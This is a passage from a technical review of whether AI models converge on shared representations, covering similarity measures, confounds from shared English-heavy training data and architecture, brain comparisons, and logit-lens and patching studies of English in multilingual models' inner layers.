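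They then made the scores also depend on how closely the lengths of shared links matched. On a moderate setting, a shared link that was 10% longer in one model counted for less than 40% of a full match. The average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. On a stricter setting, both scores fell to less than 6% of their original values, and their rise with model size also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the items are.

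The tree measure may be less global than it looks. In the example above, model A's tree links robin to sparrow, sparrow to van, van to truck, truck to uncle, and uncle to aunt. Model B's tree goes from the birds to the relatives and then to the vehicles. The trees share three of their five links, but all three join nearest neighbours, and none of the links between groups match. In real models, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by an image model and a text model were also between nearest neighbours. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but they found no clear evidence that this agreement grew with model size.

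Shi and colleagues also argue that the shuffling correction could have removed the global trend. The chance level for CKA differs between layers because some layers effectively use more dimensions than others. The zero point for the best pair of layers tends to follow the highest chance level among all the pairs, even if a different pair has the highest raw score. If that chance level grows faster than the raw score as models get larger, a rising trend can become a falling one. For example, if a small and a large model have raw scores of 0.5 and 0.6, and zero points of 0.2 and 0.45, their corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.27.

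They measured how CKA with image models changed with size in four families of text models. In this table, 1 means that the score always rises with size, and −1 that it always falls:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared only the middle layers, or only the last ones, correction did not change the direction of the trend in any family.

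This reopens the question of global agreement but does not settle it in favour of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. The LLaMA-1 trend reversed when Shi and colleagues corrected each pair of layers before choosing the best, although they had predicted that it would not. Normalising the numbers differently made the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer strongly negative for both shared neighbours and CKA. The claim that larger models agree more is therefore fragile on both measures, but the finding that image and text models share more neighbours than expected by chance is not in doubt.

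### Matching single features

All these scores compare whole representations, but an interpretability researcher who labels a feature "uncle" in one model needs to know whether another model has the same feature.

Sparse autoencoders trained separately can learn different dictionaries even from the same data, and only some of the features in one dictionary have a match in another. This is discouraging for the idea that concepts are universal. Shi and colleagues cite one likely explanation from Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unmatched features are concentrated in small groups of directions, and that these groups recur from run to run. Two autoencoders may have learned the same plane but with different axes, like the rotated toy networks described earlier.

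In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) instead trained one dictionary of features for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder, which converts its representations into the shared features, and its own decoder, which converts them back. For half of the training, all four models jointly determine which features are active, and for the other half, one randomly selected model determines this for all four. Each model's features must also reconstruct the representations of the other three.

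On average, the shared dictionary captured 80.3% of the variation in the models' representations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. A shared feature's activations in two models were 1.8 times as strongly correlated as the activations of the best-matched features from separate dictionaries. For features with a clear enough description, one description worked about as well for all the models as a separate description for each.

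This shows that one set of features can describe all four models, which is all Ognev and colleagues claim. Because the training rewards agreement, it doesn't show that each model would yield that set by itself. They got better evidence by attaching new models after fixing the dictionary, which reconstructed those models nearly as well as the models' own dictionaries did. But models that share a description could still have different categories, just as two languages can divide the same hues differently.

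Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, used sparse autoencoders to study why models agree. The similarity between image and text models was often higher when the researchers compared items by their active features instead of their full representations. They propose that each item has a small set of attributes, such as small, winged and brown for a robin. These attributes are the same for every model, but each model gives them different weights and stores them in different directions. Items that share many attributes are then neighbours in any good model, even though the distances vary, which is the pattern Gröger and colleagues reported.

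Bangachev and colleagues also found that text models agree more about common words than rare ones. The pattern fits an error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, as in ordinary sampling, so a word a hundred times rarer would have about ten times the error. Agreement about "uncle" in English is therefore weak evidence of agreement about a kinship term that rarely appears in the models' training data.

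### Translating without paired examples

In every comparison so far, the researchers knew which items corresponded. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does without this information. Its program, vec2vec, receives one text model's embeddings of a million passages and another model's embeddings of a million different passages. It learns to translate between the two models' embeddings through a shared space. The training penalises translations that a second network can tell apart from genuine embeddings, that don't return to the original embedding when translated back, or that change how similar the passages are to each other.

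To test it, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's embedding and looked for the closest match among 8,192 genuine embeddings from the other model. Between models built on different base networks, the closest match was the right passage 82% to 100% of the time. (Success between models with the same base network says less, because their embeddings matched almost perfectly without any translation.)

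The program could use only the overall shape of each set of embeddings, so this result is evidence that text models share more than local neighbourhoods. It doesn't contradict the findings of Gröger and colleagues, because they compared text models with image models. Jha and colleagues limit their version of the Platonic hypothesis to models with the same kind of data and the same training objective, and their method assumes that the language of the texts is known.

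The program did much worse on hospital records. Its success rate ranged from 1% to about 60% when it translated between models with different base networks. It had trained on questions and passages from Wikipedia, so medical language may have been too unfamiliar. For one pair of models, the success rate fell from 95% on ordinary passages to 8% on hospital records, but the average similarity between a translation and its target barely changed, from 0.87 to 0.85. This suggests that the translations were roughly right, but that many other records were also close to them.

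### Neighbours and category boundaries

Two models with exactly the same neighbours for every item would also have the same groups wherever the items fall into separate clusters. Shi and colleagues show that the lists of neighbours determine which items can be reached from any given item through a chain of neighbours. In the toy example with *k* = 1, both models give the same three pairs. Shared neighbours are therefore reasonable evidence for shared categories when the categories have gaps between them, as bird species do.

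Colours have no gaps between categories. In a series of twenty evenly spaced shades from green to blue, each shade's nearest neighbours are the ones beside it. Two models could place all twenty shades identically, and so get a perfect score on every measure, even if one started using "blue" five shades later than the other. Huh and colleagues found that text and images both yield the human layout of colours, but that layout doesn't determine where blue begins.

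A model might also stretch the distances at its own boundary, so that shades with different names are further apart. Even then, a disagreement about where the boundary lies would barely lower the neighbour score. Suppose each model has a wide gap at its boundary, and the two boundaries are five shades apart. With *k* = 2, only the four shades next to a boundary have different neighbour lists in the two models, and each of those lists differs in one neighbour out of two. The score is 0.9. Real image–text scores are so far below this that nobody could detect the effect of a moved boundary.

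Kinship raises the same problem. A father's elder and younger brothers could be nearest neighbours both in a model trained on English and in one trained on Northern Sami, whether or not either model treats them as one kind of relative. *The Concept of Representation in ML* objects more generally that measures based on how representations vary together can't settle what a representation is about. A feature that responds to uncles could stand for parents' brothers or for any man whom English speakers call "uncle", because in most text these are the same people. The paper recommends studying how a model uses its representations in a task. For "uncle", the task would have to be one where the two readings give different answers, such as a question about a mother's sister's husband.

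## Shared and English-heavy training data as an explanation of the agreement

Image and text models share more neighbours than chance would produce, and pairs of text models share many more. They may have learned the structure of the same world, but there are at least three other possible causes, which make different predictions:

| Cause | When networks should agree |
|---|---|
| The structure of the world | Whenever they learn about the same things, even from separate sources and with different designs |
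| Shared data | More when their training data overlap, or come from the same writers and photographers |
| Shared architecture | Before they have learned anything |
| Training on other models' outputs | Most with the model that produced those outputs |

These causes can act together. Many pairs of large text models have similar designs and are trained on the same web pages about the same world, so they should agree under any of the first three explanations.

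### What large models have read

*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists the training sources that developers have named. GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM were also trained on Wikipedia and collections of books. English is the most common language in Common Crawl and has the largest Wikipedia. Two models from different companies could therefore share a broad concept of "uncle" because they were trained on much of the same English text. Even a model from a Chinese company isn't automatically independent evidence, since anyone can download Common Crawl.

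These lists don't show how serious the problem is, because each developer takes a different subset of the crawl. Two models trained on it may share most of their pages or few. Measuring the confound would require knowing what fraction of documents each pair of models shares, and how much text in each language both were trained on.

The tests of agreement can also favour English. Koepke and colleagues used the English captions when they extended the Wikipedia test to a million pictures, so their test can't detect a difference that would appear only in Northern Sami.

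### Experiments that vary the data

Li and colleagues trained pairs of small networks that shared anywhere from none to all of their training data. The networks were image classifiers, image generators and text models, and both networks in a pair had the same design. In nearly every setting, pairs that shared more data had more similar representations, as measured by CKA.

But even the pairs with no items in common did not have independent data. Two text models might have learned from different passages of Shakespeare, for example. Similarly, two models trained on separate halves of the English web would share a language and most of its writers' habits, even with no pages in common. The experiment shows that sharing particular items increases agreement, but it does not measure how much agreement would remain between networks trained on different kinds of sources.

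In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the pictures the same and changed only the labels. Each picture combined a shape, a digit and a colour. The pairs of networks ranged from one naming the shape and the other the digit, to both naming all three. Networks agreed more when their labels had more in common. The labels work a little like languages that mark different distinctions, but the comparison is limited because these networks learned only to predict the labels, while a language model also has to predict everything else in the text.

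*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides the best evidence for the influence of the world. Park used the coordinates of 5,075 real cities to generate seven kinds of geometric question, such as how far apart two cities are, or whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross. Park trained networks on code numbers for the cities and the answers to the questions, but never gave them the coordinates.

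Networks that learned only one kind of question arranged the cities in very different ways, even though six of the seven kinds could be learned alone to high accuracy. For example, distance questions produced thin threads of cities, and angle questions produced a surface. When each network learned two or three kinds, CKA rose to about 0.85, even between networks with no kind in common. A network that learned all seven kinds arranged the cities in a recognisable map of the world.

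Shared questions can't explain this agreement, because the networks had none. They did share the set of cities and a single architecture, and every answer was an exact function of the same coordinates. Human writers, however, are more selective about what they describe. If all the questions depended only on latitude, a network could answer them without learning longitude, and English text may similarly give a model little reason to learn which of two uncles is older. Park's test also compared only the positions of cities, so it doesn't show where independent learners would draw the boundary of a category.

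### Networks that have learned nothing

If architecture causes the agreement, untrained networks, whose connections still have random strengths, should also agree. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models from eight families, and to untrained versions of the same models. The untrained versions agreed more than the trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that networks start out similar and training makes them less so, and that the remaining agreement reflects shared architecture and the statistics of language.

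Two other studies reached different results. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared trained and untrained versions of one pair of small models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 image models and 19 text models. The second study used some items to find the best rotation of one model onto another, then used new items to measure how closely the direction from one item to another matched in the two models. Identical directions score 1, and unrelated ones about 0.

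| Study | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Usama and Chang | Shared neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Shared neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |
| Shang and colleagues | Directions between items | Near 0 | About 0.30–0.73 |

The high CKA scores for untrained networks may mean very little. Gröger and colleagues showed that wide networks get high scores even when they produce noise. With 800 items and 3,000 numbers per item, noise scores about 0.79. Cárdenas Piepereit compared at most 48 words, and with so few items noise would score above 0.9. Training tends to concentrate a network's activity in fewer dimensions, which lowers the score expected by chance, so CKA could fall during training even if the networks were learning the same things.

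This doesn't explain why Usama and Chang found so many shared neighbours, because chance would give a score of only about 0.006. A likely reason is that their problems had words in common. An untrained network scrambles a given word the same way each time, so two problems with similar wording tend to end up close together in any such network. Cárdenas Piepereit used pairs of words chosen to look unlike each other, which would remove most of this effect. It is less clear why Shang and colleagues' untrained networks scored near zero, since captions also repeat words. Shang and colleagues rescaled each model's representations so that a few dimensions couldn't dominate, which may have removed the effect.

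Architecture can therefore produce high scores without any learning, so a high score for trained networks is weak evidence of learning unless untrained ones score much lower on the same items. Two of the three studies have at least one measure that passes this test, so some agreement seems to come from training. That agreement could still come from the world or from the training data.

Cárdenas Piepereit also asked whether architecture or the source of the data better predicts agreement between trained models. Three of the models came from different companies but had the same basic design, in which each word can draw only on earlier words. Their CKA scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 with each other and from 0.013 to 0.11 with a fourth model, in which words can also draw on later ones. On the measure of shared neighbours, the two ranges overlapped. This is weak evidence that architecture is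 the better predictor. The fourth model also had a different training objective, and models from different companies may have been trained on many of the same pages.

If models agree because they learn about the same world, they should also agree most where they have got the world right. Usama and Chang found the opposite overall. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Shared neighbours followed the same pattern. Maths was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic. On hard problems the models spread their attention more evenly over the words, which could make them look alike because none had identified the words that mattered.

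### Learning from other models

Two networks can also resemble each other because one learned from the other. In relational distillation, one network learns to reproduce the similarities between items in another network. Shang and colleagues report that this makes the directions between items agree more, while ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a new task) makes them agree less. Copying can therefore raise the score that Shang and colleagues treat as evidence of a shared reality.

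Language models increasingly learn from text that other models have written, and the effect is harder to estimate. Koepke and colleagues found that recent text models don't continue the upward trend, even when they left out models trained to follow instructions or to imitate another model's reasoning. But they checked only the trend, not the amount of agreement, and they could not remove AI-written pages from the models' original training data.

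### Pictures and text

Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis have a good reply to the worry about shared data. An image model trained only on pixels has not been trained on the text model's web pages. If the two models agree, the obvious thing they have in common is the world that both the images and the text depict.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found more of this agreement than earlier tests had. They used two collections of photographs that people had described in captions. The best pairs of image and text models shared over 30% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. These best pairs agreed more than the two halves of CLIP, a model trained on matching pictures and captions, which shared 29% to 32%. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*,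 review an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched ten classes of pictures to their names with up to 100% accuracy, without using any matched examples.

These results make it unlikely that shared documents are the whole explanation. But people also took the photographs and chose what to photograph. Ramidi and Scharp point out that ordinary cameras record only the wavelengths human eyes can see, usually from human eye level, and that compression discards details people tend not to notice.

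Suppose brides in one society wear white dresses and cut tall cakes. Photographs from that society will often show the dresses and cakes together, and its writers will often mention them in the same sentence. An image model and a text model trained on these pictures and texts would both learn to relate white dresses to tall cakes. Their agreement would accurately reflect a custom of that particular society.

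Ramidi and Scharp make a similar point with dragons. The word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. Even though dragons don't exist, models can agree about them because people write about them and draw them consistently.

The captions add another layer of selection, because someone chose what to mention about each photograph, and that choice affects the results. Herbst and colleagues measured the correlation between a text model's score on a knowledge test and its agreement with an image model. The correlation was 0.66 for long, careful descriptions, 0.46 for captions from Wikipedia, and 0.26, which is not statistically significant, for short captions written by AI. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the careful descriptions to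 a tenth of their length.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared different captions for the same picture, using a score that stands in for human preferences. Image and text models agreed more when the caption scored higher. The paper concludes that the models have converged on common meanings that match human judgement. One would also expect this result if both kinds of model had learned from things that people made.

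The remaining disagreement may be more informative than the agreement. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that image and text models can't fully converge at any size, because their data contain different information. For example, captioning a plain coloured picture as "green" leaves out the shade. Koepke and colleagues found that missing detail is only part of the problem. Longer captions improved agreement between image and text models, but it levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words, well below the agreement between two image models or two text models.

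An image model receives the shades themselves, while a text model learns about colour largely through the words a language uses to divide those shades. If a text model had learned its colour boundaries from English, the effect would probably appear in the fine detail, where image and text models disagree.

A universalist can answer that people photograph and write about dogs because dogs exist. Ramidi and Scharp accept much of this. In their account, patterns in the world produce patterns in human experience, which appear in both pictures and text. The world is still a cause of the agreement, but only through what people notice and choose to record.

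### Brains

Huh and colleagues also cited similarities between networks and brains in support of their Platonic hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scanning studies of such similarities. In most of them, researchers gave the same stories or pictures to people and to a model, and tested how well a simple formula could predict the brain activity from the model's representations. The predictions tended to be more accurate for larger and more capable models, and the review concludes that the evidence supports the hypothesis.

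One of the studies it covers casts doubt on the role of size. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. Once they controlled for width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. A formula with more numbers to work with can fit brain activity better whatever the numbers mean, and comparisons between networks have the same problem.

Even a perfect match between a language model and a human brain would not settle whether their shared concepts are universal, because the model learned to predict text that human brains produced. If people had an odd way of grouping things that no other species shared, a model trained on their writing would probably pick it up and so match their brains better.

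Comparisons between brains avoid this difficulty. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of different photographs. They summarised each person's brain activity separately, then found rotations that aligned the summaries without knowing which pictures corresponded. They tested the rotations on 515 photographs that everyone had seen. On average, the closest match in another person's brain activity came from the same photograph 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance.

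This is impressive evidence that people's brains arrange what they see in similar ways. But all the photographs came from one collection and all the brains were human, so the experiment is similar to the one in which two networks learned from different passages of Shakespeare.

Other animals are a better test because they don't have human languages. Ramidi and Scharp cite an experiment by Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues, who compared brain activity in humans and macaque monkeys for the same 92 pictures of objects. Pictures that produced similar activity in humans tended to produce similar activity in the monkeys. But macaques have eyes and visual systems much like ours, so shared biology could explain the result as easily as the structure of the world could.

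### Agreement does not settle what a feature is about

Even if the world caused all the agreement, it would not follow that the models represent the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* makes this objection using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state of your brain occurs whenever you see a dog, and also when you see a horse in poor light. The state might mean "dog" and sometimes be mistaken, or it might mean "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be correct. The circumstances in which it occurs fit both meanings. A second brain with the same state in the same circumstances wouldn't settle which meaning is right, because it would fit both too.

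Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. If the state evolved because it helped animals respond to dogs, then it means "dog", and its response to a horse is an error. Networks have no such evolutionary history, but the paper draws on Nicholas Shea, who argues that learning can also give a state its function, through the state's role in the system's successes.

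This answer may not help the Platonic hypothesis. Basic training rewards a text model for predicting the next word, so the function of its "uncle" feature might be to indicate where writers use the word "uncle". If later training rewarded correct answers about who inherits a farm, the same feature could gain a function related to families. Two models might then have matching features that represent different things.

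Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether representations that match across models also have the same effects. A small network learned to convert one model's representations into another's. For three pairs of models, it found the right representation among 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the converted representations into the second model while it was writing. In one pair, 23% of the resulting texts were closer to the intended question than to any of the other 19, compared with none when the inserted representation came from the wrong question. In the other two pairs, no texts were closest to the intended question. Each pair had only 30 trials, but the result shows that representations can match well without playing the same role.

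### An experiment that could separate the world from the data

A better test would separately control the world, what people say about it, and the design of the networks. Park's cities are a good starting point. Ramidi and Scharp also recommend simulated worlds, because researchers know exactly what is in them.

One could simulate villages full of families, and writers who describe them. In some villages, a father's elder brother inherits the farm, while in others birth order makes no difference to anything. Some writers have one word for all uncles, and others have a separate word for each kind. The question is whether a network learns to distinguish elder from younger uncles:

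| | One word for all uncles | A word for each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Elder brothers inherit | Yes, if the world decides | Yes, on either account |
| Birth order makes no difference | No, on either account | Yes, if the words decide |

Each network would need its own villages and documents, so that no two networks shared any text or learned from each other's output. Comparing several architectures, and untrained versions of each, would show how much of the agreement came from design. The test should also go beyond overall similarity, which barely detects differences in the boundaries between concepts. For example, it could describe a new family and check whether the network predicts the correct brother as heir.

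A text model would almost certainly learn the distinction wherever the writers make it, because it has to predict their words. The top left of the table is more informative because the distinction exists in the world there but not in the vocabulary. The researchers should also vary how often writers mention who inherits. If networks learn the distinction only when writers mention inheritance often, the world shapes their concepts only to the extent that writers choose to describe it. Other networks could learn from simulated cameras placed at random, so that nobody chooses what to film.

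Real languages can't provide such a clean test. Northern Sami and English differ in their words for uncles, but their speakers also live in different places, have different customs and write about different things.

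## What the inner layers of multilingual models contain

Researchers can avoid differences between networks by studying one model that handles many languages. They give it the same sentence in two languages and compare what happens in its inner layers. Several teams have found English there, even when neither the prompt nor the answer was in English. It is harder to tell whether such a model also uses English categories.

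### How the logit lens works

A language model ends with a table that has one row of numbers for each token it can write. In Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, the table has 32,000 rows. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last layer's list of numbers by each row, number by number, and adds up the products for each row to get a score, called a logit. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

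Every layer's list has the same length, so a researcher using the logit lens can put a middle layer's list through the same table.

Suppose that each list has only two numbers. The first is high when the next word should mean "flower", and the second is positive for Chinese and negative for English. The model can write two words, "flower" with the row (1.5, −1) and the Chinese *huā* with the row (1, 1):

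| | List | Score for "flower" | Score for *huā* | Probability of "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (2, 0) | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Last layer | (2, 2) | 1 | 4 | 5% |

The middle layer's list contains no information about language, because its second number is zero. The lens still gives "flower", because the English word's row has a larger first number. English words could easily have larger first numbers in a model that learned mostly from English text, so a concept may belong to no language even when the lens gives an English word for it.

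### English before the answer

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. They gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word such as *fleur*, and tracked its prediction of the next token from layer to layer. Two other tasks were repeating a Chinese word and filling in the missing word in a Chinese sentence.

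In the translation and fill-in tasks, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese from layer 71. The results for German, French and Russian were similar. In most languages, the probability of the English word rose first even when the model only had to repeat a word.

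Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work in an abstract "concept space" that lies nearer to English words than to others, because the model saw so much English. Their sketch of this space works like the toy example above. This is a more cautious conclusion than that the model translates the prompt into English, finds the answer and translates it back. They measured how far each middle-layer list points in directions that affect the word scores at all, and the result was only about 20% of the value for a typical word's row. The lens therefore misses much of the information in each list.

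The result also depends on the model's vocabulary. Every Chinese test word was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones. When the model repeated Chinese words, the probability of the Chinese word rose at the same time as that of the English word, instead of after it. The model seems to go through English less when a language has its own tokens for whole words.

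Other versions of the lens first adjust the middle layer's list to resemble a last-layer list, using an adjustment fitted on a sample of text. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, found that the language of the sample can change the language of the output words. At one layer of the model Ministral-3-8B, a lens fitted on English text and one fitted on Chinese text gave different most likely tokens for every prompt. Refitting a lens on text in the same language changed the most likely token for at most 10% of prompts. In Qwen3.5-9B, lenses fitted on English and German gave different most likely tokens for up to 87% of prompts.

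He and colleagues broke the scores down into features that many words share, such as one for software defects. At one layer of the Qwen model, the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens for 81% of prompts, so the English and German lenses often gave different words for the same content. The plain lens that Wendler's team used is not fitted to any text, but its table of rows comes from a model trained mostly on English.

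### Which words appear in English first

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, looked at whole sentences that four models wrote in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. The small words *du* and *le* did not appear in English first. Overall, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while articles and prepositions rarely did in two of the models.

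The models differed in how often this happened. The figures for Mandarin are the clearest, because words in Dutch, French and German can be spelled the same as in English:

| Model | Languages it was trained on | Mandarin words whose English equivalent appeared in the inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

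English was less common in models that had learned more languages, though four models are too few to rule out other causes. Schut and colleagues suggest that larger models might also rely on English less. Aya doesn't fit that pattern, since it has half as many parameters as the Llama model.

Researchers also tested whether English representations affect what a model writes. A steering vector is the difference between two representations, such as the representation of "love" minus that of "hate". Adding this vector to an inner layer while the model is writing pushes the text towards love. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with those made from sentences in the language the model was writing.

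Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose their main words in a space centred on English. The models may instead have learned English best, so that English sentences give the cleanest estimate of a concept shared by all the languages. Some of the study's other results fit this explanation. Steering vectors for the same topic were fairly similar across languages, though each had a part specific to its language. When the researchers blended a model's Dutch and English representations of "the capital of Canada", its accuracy barely fell, and the blend mainly affected the language of its answer.

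### Opposites in three languages

In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and oppositeness activated in all three languages and led to features for largeness. Separate features that track the language of the prompt determined whether the answer was "large", *grand* or the Chinese word.

To check this, the researchers replaced the features for oppositeness with features for synonyms, which they had found using an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. The researchers had to make the synonym features six times as active as usual. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.

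English was still the default. The largeness features had stronger direct connections to the English word "large" than to its French or Chinese equivalents, which depended more on the language features. This resembles the toy example, in which a neutral concept produces an English word unless something changes the language.

Anthropic also found that larger models share more between languages. The proportion of features shared was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, found a similar trend in 20 open models. They looked for neurons (here, single rows or columns of a model's parameters) whose removal clearly changed the model's output in a given language. Some of these neurons mattered in all six languages they tested. In newer models of the same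 series, a higher proportion of the neurons were shared in this way, and removing the shared ones tended to do more damage relative to removing the rest.

This finding shows that models increasingly use the same parts for different languages, and Chen and colleagues take it as evidence against the idea that models think in English. But English was one of the six languages, so a neuron needed for all six could still be part of a concept whose boundaries follow English.

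The sharing is also incomplete. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, gave Llama 3 8B the same thousand questions in each of five languages. The representations started in separate regions, moved together in the middle layers and separated again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed near English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with the others. This suggests that the middle layers do not hold one perfectly neutral set of concepts, since a language's distance from English still mattered there.

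### Copying a concept into another prompt

The lens shows what researchers can read from a representation, which may differ from what the model uses. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this with activation patching. They ran Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, on two prompts. The first asked it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the list for the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

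| Layer at which they copied the list | The model's answer | What the copied list determined |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 12 | The Chinese word for "lemon" | Nothing |
| Layer 12 to about layer 16 | *limone*, Italian for "lemon" | The language |
| From about layer 16 | *libro*, Italian for "book" | The language and the concept |

So at the last token, the output language was in place before the concept. Either the model stored the concept separately from the language, or it had a German concept of a book and a specific way of translating it into Italian.

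If concept and language are separate, a word's representation is roughly a sum:

representation of *Buch* = "book" + German

Dumas and colleagues averaged a model's representations of the word for "book" over prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, then put the average in place of "lemon" in a prompt asking for a Chinese translation. If the languages share a concept of "book", averaging should keep it and blur the rest, whereas if each language has its own concept, the average should be a confusing mixture. The average worked better than the representation from a single language at producing the Chinese word for "book". Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't help, so the benefit came from mixing languages. Several other models, including the multilingual Aya 23 and the Chinese Qwen 1.5, gave the same result. Models could also write a good definition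 of the word from the average alone.

None of the five input languages was English, so the shared concept does not depend on an English word in the prompt. This is the best evidence that the models use something common to many languages. However, the concept that the languages share could still be an English one.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found that word order is also a separate part of translation. In Llama 3 8B, copied representations determined the word order from layer 14, the language from layer 17 and the concept from layer 19. The paper also used the lens on phrases such as "the red apple". When the model translated the phrase from German into French, which puts the noun first, the lens gave the English word "apple" where French needed *pomme*. When it translated from French into German, the lens gave "red" first. A model that wrote out an English phrase and then translated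 it would have started with "red" both times.

The order of these steps varies by task. Dumas and colleagues cite work by Constanza Fierro and colleagues, who found that the concept came before the language in questions about facts.

### When the output language is settled

Single words are an easy case, so Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used whole sentences. They looked for sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well between one pair of languages (such as Hindi to English) but badly between another (such as Kashmiri to Chinese). They copied the last token's representation from the good translation into the bad one, again one layer at a time. For comparison, they also copied it from the good translation of an unrelated sentence.

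When the good translation was into English, copying before layer 15 had almost no effect. Between layers 15 and 16, the output switched to English in most cases, and a score for similarity to the correct English translation jumped from about 8 to 28.5 out of 100. The unrelated sentence worked just as well as the matching one, so the copied list supplied the language but not the content.

Content arrived one layer later. In a multiple-choice reading test, copying from a language in which the model had answered correctly gave an accuracy of 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying from an unrelated question stayed near the 25% expected by chance. When the good translation was into a language other than English, the switch mostly came at layers 22 to 24 and affected fewer sentences. The order was the same in two other models:

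| Model | Layers in total | Switch to English | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer describe the first stage as a default English signal. That fits the lens results, but the lists that caused the switch at layer 16 came from prompts that asked for English. The switch shows that a request for English takes effect early, but it doesn't quite show that a model passes through English on its way to Chinese. A separate check with the logit lens, which involves no copying, supported the same order of layers.

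They also tried to cause the switch by adding and removing sparse autoencoder features that they had linked to the languages involved. This had no effect on the output language, whereas copying the whole representation turned 76% to 97% of outputs into English. For closely related pairs such as Norwegian and Swedish, a few features captured the difference between the languages well, but neither those features nor the full representation reliably changed the output. A feature labelled "English" therefore doesn't necessarily control when the model writes English.

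### Models trained on more Japanese or Chinese

If English appears in the middle layers because it dominates the training data, models trained on a different mix of languages should give different results. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues compared three models of the same size in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024). Llama 2 had almost no Japanese in its training data. Swallow is Llama 2 with further training on text that was 90% Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

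When the models were writing Japanese, the lens showed English in Llama 2's middle layers, a mixture of English and Japanese in Swallow's, and mainly Japanese in LLM-jp's. When LLM-jp wrote languages that were rare in its training data, its middle layers leaned towards Japanese for Chinese and towards English for French. The favoured language therefore does not have to be English, and a model can have more than one.

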